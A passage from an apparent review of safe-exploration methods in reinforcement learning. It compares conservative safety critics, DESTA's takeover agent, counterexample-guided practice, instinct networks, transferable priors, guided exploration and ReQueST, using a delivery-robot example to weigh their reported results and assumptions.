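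Domain knowledge can also improve performance. In *Don't do it*, the best score in Space Invaders rose from 1,155 to 1,670 when rules guided the agent throughout training. The games suit this approach because a player has to survive to score well. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) expresses an expert's safety knowledge in first-order logic and rewards the agent when its predicted next state satisfies the rules. The paper compares this method in Safety Gym with ordinary algorithms and with versions that use an adaptive penalty.

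| Method | Average return | Share of constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 16% |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 42% |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.15 | 83% |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.61 | 83% |
| System III | 0.75 | 95% |

These experiments fell far short of the first demand, to leave the task reward unchanged. Barez and colleagues ignored the environment's own reward, so the agent learned only from the rules, which also described the goal.

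Writing such knowledge down is laborious. *Don't do it* describes the manual work as "both cumbersome and time-consuming", although its rules cover only simple games. Barez and colleagues call generating expert constraints challenging and domain-dependent. Mistakes are also easy to make. *System III* gives its rule for a slippery grid in two forms. One requires the agent to stay at least a minimum distance from unsafe squares, but the other reverses the inequality, presumably by a misprint, and would require the agent to stay close to them.

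Specific knowledge also transfers poorly. Each game in *Don't do it* needed its own rules, because a rule about cars in Freeway is useless in Frostbite, where the danger is falling into water. A company with one robot on one route should mark the short path as dangerous. But a company that sends robots to a thousand unfamiliar towns cannot mark every path, so a robot that can learn about danger for itself is much more valuable there.

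## Methods that learn where the danger lies

A robot in an unfamiliar town has no map of the dangerous paths. It can learn about them from its own crashes, from training in another setting, or from people who judge hypothetical behaviour generated by a program. Methods that use this evidence instead of hand-written rules come closest to making reinforcement learning safe without changing the task reward, banning exploration or relying on domain knowledge.

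### A critic that overestimates risk

Bharadhwaj and colleagues propose conservative safety critics (CSC), a method that needs only a failure signal. Like intrinsic fear, CSC trains a second network to recognise danger. This network, the safety critic, estimates Q_C(s, a), the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The safety critic learns much as an ordinary critic learns from rewards, except that a failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0.

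An agent that has rarely failed has little evidence of danger, so a critic that merely fitted this evidence would approve many actions that have not gone wrong yet. CSC therefore biases the critic upwards. During training, the program adjusts the estimates to minimise

α ( E_data[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C] ) + ½ E_data[ (Q_C − target)² ]

The squared term is standard and pulls each estimate towards the target derived from the failure signal. In the other term, E_policy averages over the actions the current policy would choose, and E_data over the actions the agent took. Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions the policy favours and lowers them for actions the data cover well. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning rewards from stored data, but its sign is reversed to produce overestimates instead of underestimates.

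If each action had its own entry in a table, the minimum would be at

Q_C = target + α ( π/μ − 1 )

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and μ is the action's share of the data. Suppose the delivery robot's policy chooses each path half the time, but only a tenth of its stored trips took the short path. With α at 0.05, one of the values that Bharadhwaj's team tried, the estimate for the short path is 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.3, or three times the true risk. The estimate for the long path drops slightly below 0, but the average over the policy's choices rises from 0.05 to about 0.14.

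The bias disappears when the data match the policy. At the other extreme, if the policy proposes a path that the robot has never taken, nothing in the formula stops the estimate of its danger from rising. (A neural network is less predictable, because changing one estimate also changes others.) The critic can therefore treat a path as dangerous before any crash, just because it is unfamiliar. Rejecting the path keeps it out of the data, so the estimate keeps rising as long as the policy proposes it. This could keep the robot off a short path that is safe.

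The agent uses the critic to screen its own actions. It draws an action from its policy and accepts it if Q_C is no higher than

(1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the last round of episodes)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest estimate. With γ at 0.99 and χ at 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures. If more than 3% of episodes in the last round ended in failure, the threshold is negative, so the agent usually has to settle for whatever looks least dangerous.

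CSC changes the task reward. The policy learns to maximise task return minus λ times the estimated danger, and λ adapts during training, as it does in other Lagrangian methods.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε_C is the largest change in the probability of failure that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With the experimental settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the final term is about 1,400 times ε_C. The bound therefore establishes very little unless Δ is at least roughly 14 times ε_C. A larger α increases Δ, but too large an overestimate leaves the agent with no acceptable actions. The limit of 100 draws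 avoids that deadlock but breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

Another theorem shows that the shortfall in task return shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, apart from a term that depends on the sum of all past values of λ. The argument that this sum stays bounded assumes that λ falls throughout training, but λ should normally rise whenever the agent fails too often.

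The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to reach a goal without getting stuck in traps. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its task reward was comparable or better. CPO and a safety critic built from 20 networks also ended with almost no failures, but CSC reached that level much sooner.

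Even with χ set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times at first, and its failure rate fell below the permitted level only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that learns only from its own failures must fail a few times. When they gave the car 1,000 stored examples that someone had marked as safe or unsafe, failures fell further. The walking robot was so hard to train that they started every method from a controller that could already stand.

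### A safety agent that pays to take over

CSC gives one policy two goals. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, give each goal to a separate agent. A task agent proposes an action, and a safety agent either lets it pass or takes over and acts instead. If a_t is the action carried out at step t, the two objectives are

task agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ]
safety agent: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( −L(s_t, a_t) − c · I_t ) ]

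R is the task reward and L measures safety violations. I_t is 1 if the safety agent takes over and 0 otherwise, so c is the penalty for each takeover. Without this penalty, the safety agent's objective would not favor leaving the task agent in control.

The safety agent should take over when

expected harm after the task agent's action − expected harm after its own action ≥ c

where harm includes future violations and the price of future takeovers. If a crash counts as 1 for the delivery robot, the short path has an expected harm of 0.1 and the long path 0. The safety agent therefore takes over at any price up to 0.1. At a price of 0.2 it never does, and the robot crashes on a tenth of its trips. If the crash probability were 0.1%, the price could be at most 0.001.

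Setting the takeover penalty is thus similar to setting a crash penalty, but has the advantage that the condition does not include the task reward. When the company raised the reward for urgent parcels, a crash penalty of 15 stopped working, but a takeover penalty of 0.05 would work at any reward.

Ideally, a program would learn both sides of the condition and compare them, but Mguni and colleagues found this unstable. They instead trained a third policy to make the yes-or-no choice, using the same payoffs as the safety agent. They prove that the underlying learning rule converges, including with a simple linear approximation, but they do not bound the number of violations during learning. The proofs also assume an ergodic environment, which rules out crashes from which the robot never recovers.

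The experiments compared DESTA with six algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods. In the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The game doesn't define safety violations, so the researchers counted one whenever the craft drifted more than a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. DESTA had the highest score and the lowest safety cost after training, and its cost per step was also the lowest throughout training.

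In Frozen Lake, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 100, with a safety cost of 10 for each visit to a dangerous square. The reward was noisy and arrived only 70% of the time. DESTA solved the task faster than the other methods and at the lowest safety cost. From the starting square, the agent could reach the goal by going down or right, but going down led into danger. The safety agent learned to take over at once and move right.

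A third task shows more directly the effect of separating the goals. The shortest route to a goal ran through a zone where each stop had a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 100. DESTA learned the shortest route around the zone, while the other methods went through it for the higher reward. The safety agent can also protect an existing task agent. When it was attached to a policy that had learned the route from reward alone, it produced a policy that solved the task safely.

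Mguni and colleagues write that DESTA needs no prior knowledge of the environment's model or of the unsafe states. The agents are indeed given neither, but the environment supplies L, and the paper lists access to a cost function among the assumptions that other methods make. If L only indicates that a violation has just occurred, it is a failure signal, which the third demand permits. The Lunar Lander threshold fits that description, since it defines failure without showing the agents how to avoid it. The takeover penalty is harder to reconcile with the third demand, because a suitable value depends on how likely and how severe the violations are. It was 5 in the route-finding task, 0.5 in Lunar Lander and 0.1 in Frozen Lake.

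Apart from the safety agent's penalty for intervening, DESTA can meet all three demands as worded. The task agent learns from the unedited reward for whatever action the robot carries out, and it can explore wherever the safety agent leaves it in control. However, the safety agent has to learn where the danger is. If it initially expects no harm from either path, any penalty outweighs the benefit it expects from intervening, so it will not block the short path until the robot has crashed there.

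### Practising on past failures

If some crashes are unavoidable, the agent can at least learn as much as possible from each one. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) let the agent train on its failures in a small simulation. The safety requirement limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The method has to build its model from the agent's own experience, unlike shields, which engineers build from a given model.

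1. The agent explores the real environment, and the program records each visited state as safe or unsafe. Until the agent has reached an unsafe state, the program treats everything as safe.
2. The program groups the states into boxes. Every unsafe state found so far must lie in a box marked unsafe, and a limited share of safe states may end up there too.
3. It estimates the probabilities of moving between boxes from how often the agent has done so, and merges neighbouring boxes that behave alike.
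4. A model checker, a program that calculates what a model allows, tests whether the probability of reaching an unsafe box can exceed the limit. If it can, the program extracts a counterexample, which is the smallest part of the model in which this happens.
5. The agent practises inside the counterexample, with a penalty each time it reaches an unsafe state, and then returns to the real environment.

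The program can exclude choices it has already used and search again, so the agent can practise on several different ways of failing. Suppose the delivery robot has crashed twice in 20 trips on the short path and the limit is 5%. The estimated risk is 10%, so the counterexample is the single decision to take that path. The robot can then repeat this decision hundreds of times in simulation, and each simulated crash lowers its estimate of the path's value. Real trips still earn the ordinary reward, which may raise the estimate again. If it does, the robot needs another round of practice.

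The penalties violate the requirement to leave the task reward unchanged, although they apply only in the simulation. The method doesn't ban exploration, and the agent needs only a failure signal. Ji and Filieri report comparable task rewards and an average improvement in safety of 40.3% over standard Q-learning and deep Q-networks, and 29.1% over earlier related methods. Their abstract describes these figures as reductions in violations, while their introduction describes them as increases in the rate of safe exploration. If they are reductions in violations, the agent still committed about 60 violations for every 100 committed by the standard algorithms. The agent can rehearse only dangers it has already met, so the method helps it avoid repeating failures more than it prevents the first one.

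### Bringing experience from somewhere else

To avoid even its first crash, the robot has to start with some idea of what is dangerous. It could learn this through earlier training in a setting where failures matter less.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi took their inspiration from inborn fears, such as infants' fear of snakes. As in their later version, an instinct network can override the policy that learns the task. The instinct stays fixed, and the agent carries out a blend of the two networks' actions:

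action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

The instinct also sets m, which runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the policy has full control, and at 0 the instinct does.

An evolutionary program produced both networks. In each generation it tested 480 candidates on a flat map with four hazardous areas. Each candidate practised reaching four goals in turn, and the program selected those that got closest while spending the fewest steps in the hazards. The evolved agents then had to learn the way to a goal again from rewards, without seeing the goal. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, and distance scores closer to 0 are better.

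| Agent | Violations while learning | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random policy without an instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Violations fell from 75.9 to 0.05, but a policy that evolved without an instinct was just as safe because it stayed away from the goals. The instinct's contribution was therefore to let the agent get close to the goals safely. When paired with a policy it had not evolved alongside, the instinct prevented only a little more than half of the violations. Evolution also required about 3.8 million steps per generation, at 2,000 steps per goal, and early candidates often entered the hazards.

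The later version, in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replaces evolution with two stages of ordinary training. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals on a map without hazards. They then froze that policy, added 24 hazards, and trained an instinct to protect it. This instinct sees the action that the policy proposes, so it can respond to a policy it has never met. Its reward at each step was

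(1 − 100h) × m × progress towards the goal × 15

where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere. If the robot moves 0.01 closer to the goal with m at 1, the instinct earns 0.15 on safe ground and loses 14.85 in a hazard. If m is 0, it earns nothing either way. The instinct therefore does best by leaving the policy alone until a hazard is near. As printed, the formula also rewards the instinct when the robot moves away from the goal inside a hazard, though a policy that already heads for the goal will seldom do that.

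The instinct then protected a new, random policy while it learned to press the correct one of four buttons. In a typical run, the robot spent 608 steps in hazards over about 64,500 episodes, or less than one step per hundred episodes. On the original version of this task, which has different sensors, ordinary methods average about 200 steps in hazards per episode and constrained methods about 25. The protected robot moved more cautiously and scored slightly lower than the unprotected ones. When the task was to push a box to a goal, it avoided hazards almost completely and scored about as well as the unprotected robots.

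These counts leave out the instinct's own training, which took about 64,500 more episodes with collisions allowed. The new tasks also subtracted a penalty for hazards from the reward, so the agent learned from a modified reward, though the override itself does not require the penalty. Perhaps most importantly, the robot had sensors that responded only to hazards, which gave it much of the knowledge that the delivery robot lacks.

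In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) look for actions that were bad in every earlier task, so they need no separate measure of harm. An agent that has learned to reach several goals in the same building has a set of Q-values for each goal. Turning left may be right for one goal and wrong for another, but walking into a wall is wrong for all of them. For each task, the program calculates how far an action's value falls below the best action's, relative to the best action's value. It flags actions whose shortfall is large and consistent across tasks, and from these it learns a further set of Q-values, which they call a prior.

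In a new task, the prior screens only exploratory actions. If the agent proposes one that the prior rates below average for that state, the program makes it pick another at random, with probability ρ. Let A be the number of actions, U the number of unsafe ones and C the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action. Compared with ε-greedy exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

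1 − ρ(AC − U)/(A − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ at 0.95, a perfect prior cuts unsafe exploration to 5% of its former level. If C is 0.9, the figure is about 18%. Keeping ρ below 1 ensures that the agent can still try every action, so it still takes some dangerous ones.

Karimpanal and colleagues used priors from three or four earlier tasks in a grid with walls, an island surrounded by water, and a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards. In all three environments, agents with a prior had fewer accidents and learned better than the same agents without one. In Safety Gym, a Lagrangian method was much safer still, but it had access to the hazard costs and performed poorly on the task.

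The prior can detect only dangers that reduced the return in earlier tasks. In the grid, hitting a wall lowered the reward by 1 point. The delivery robot's reward includes no such penalty, and comparing Q-values would rate the long path as worse. Priors also depend on the layout. The old prior helped in learning a new one when the researchers added or removed some walls, but it was slightly worse than starting from nothing when they moved most walls two squares up and to the right.

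*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a guide to explore safely without knowing what the later task will be. The guide trains in a laboratory or simulator, where it receives safety costs but no task reward. A small reward for moving around keeps it from standing still. Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, starts each episode, and the guide takes over until the end of the episode if an unsafe event occurs. The student also receives a bonus for acting as the guide would, which becomes stronger while the student is unsafe. This bonus changes the reward, so the method fails the first requirement, that the task reward stay unchanged.

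The tests used three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with up to eight hazards. Only this method and one that had an expert already able to do the real task kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on that task. A student without the guide's help exceeded the limit early on. A student that learned only from the guide's actions stayed safe but did not find the best safe policy. Gradually handing control from the guide to the student failed to keep training safe in two of the three tasks.

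The guide takes over only after the first unsafe event, which a limit on average cost allows. That may be soon enough for a robot that bumps a vase, but it is too late for the delivery robot, whose first unsafe event is the crash.

Earlier training of this kind means that nobody has to write down where the danger is, but in each of these methods the agent still finds out by failing somewhere else. Yang and colleagues say they leave the guide's training out of their evaluation because one guide can serve many tasks. If a delivery company needs 100 crashes to teach a robot what dangerous paths look like, and the training then prevents one crash in each town, it will have prevented as many crashes as it caused after 100 towns. If the practice crashes happen at low speed into foam barriers, they do less damage, and the training may be worthwhile from the first town.

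This works only if the practice area contains the relevant dangers and they look similar in the real task. In a simulator, a person has to add them, so the method again relies on domain knowledge. The guarantee that a safe guide stays safe in the real task assumes that the same actions lead to the same costs in both settings. The two-worlds argument still applies to any path unlike anything in the robot's training.

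### Danger that nobody has to experience

A person can often tell that something is dangerous without seeing it happen. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), uses this ability. A program invents short sequences of behaviour, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Each label corresponds to a fixed reward, and the agent plans its actions to maximise the predicted total reward.

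Before it can invent anything, the program needs a model of how the environment works. It learns one from stored experience, then creates sequences τ that maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the model considers the sequence, and λ controls how realistic it has to be. J takes four forms in turn, each with its own purpose.

- *Disagreement among the networks* leads to questions whose answers are likely to change their predictions.
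- *High predicted reward* brings up behaviour that the networks may wrongly consider good, so the person can correct them before the agent acts on the mistake.
- *Low predicted reward* produces dangerous situations that the agent would seldom reach by itself.
- *Novelty* covers parts of the environment that earlier questions missed.

Human blocking was slow in *Trial without Error* because a person had to wait for the agent to attempt a catastrophe. Producing dangerous situations on request addresses this problem.

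One test used a square map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started at the lower left and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started at the upper right and had to find its way around. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any while it collected labels, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Two methods that collected labels only on behaviour the agent had carried out learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents entered the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where the agent saw only images, and it needed fewer labels than a version that picked imagined sequences at random.

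All the labels came from simulated users who always applied the correct rule. A real person might misjudge an unfamiliar scene, especially an unrealistic one. On the square map, λ was 0, so the program could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. In the racing game, strictly realistic sequences worked best.

These experiments trained the model on data from random actions, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data may take the agent into unsafe states. They suggest reusing the model for many later tasks, so that this stage isn't repeated for each one, or learning from safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

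ReQueST does not fit well with the demand to leave the task reward unchanged, because it learns the whole reward from a person. A company could keep its own reward and use the person's labels only to block actions. This would still rely on domain knowledge, since someone has to recognise the dangers of each environment, even if nobody has to list them in advance. For the delivery robot, the program might show an employee an imagined trip down the short path. If the picture shows a steep, icy street, the employee can mark it as unsafe, and the robot need never crash there. This does not help if the street looks like any other, because the employee then knows no more about the danger than the robot does.
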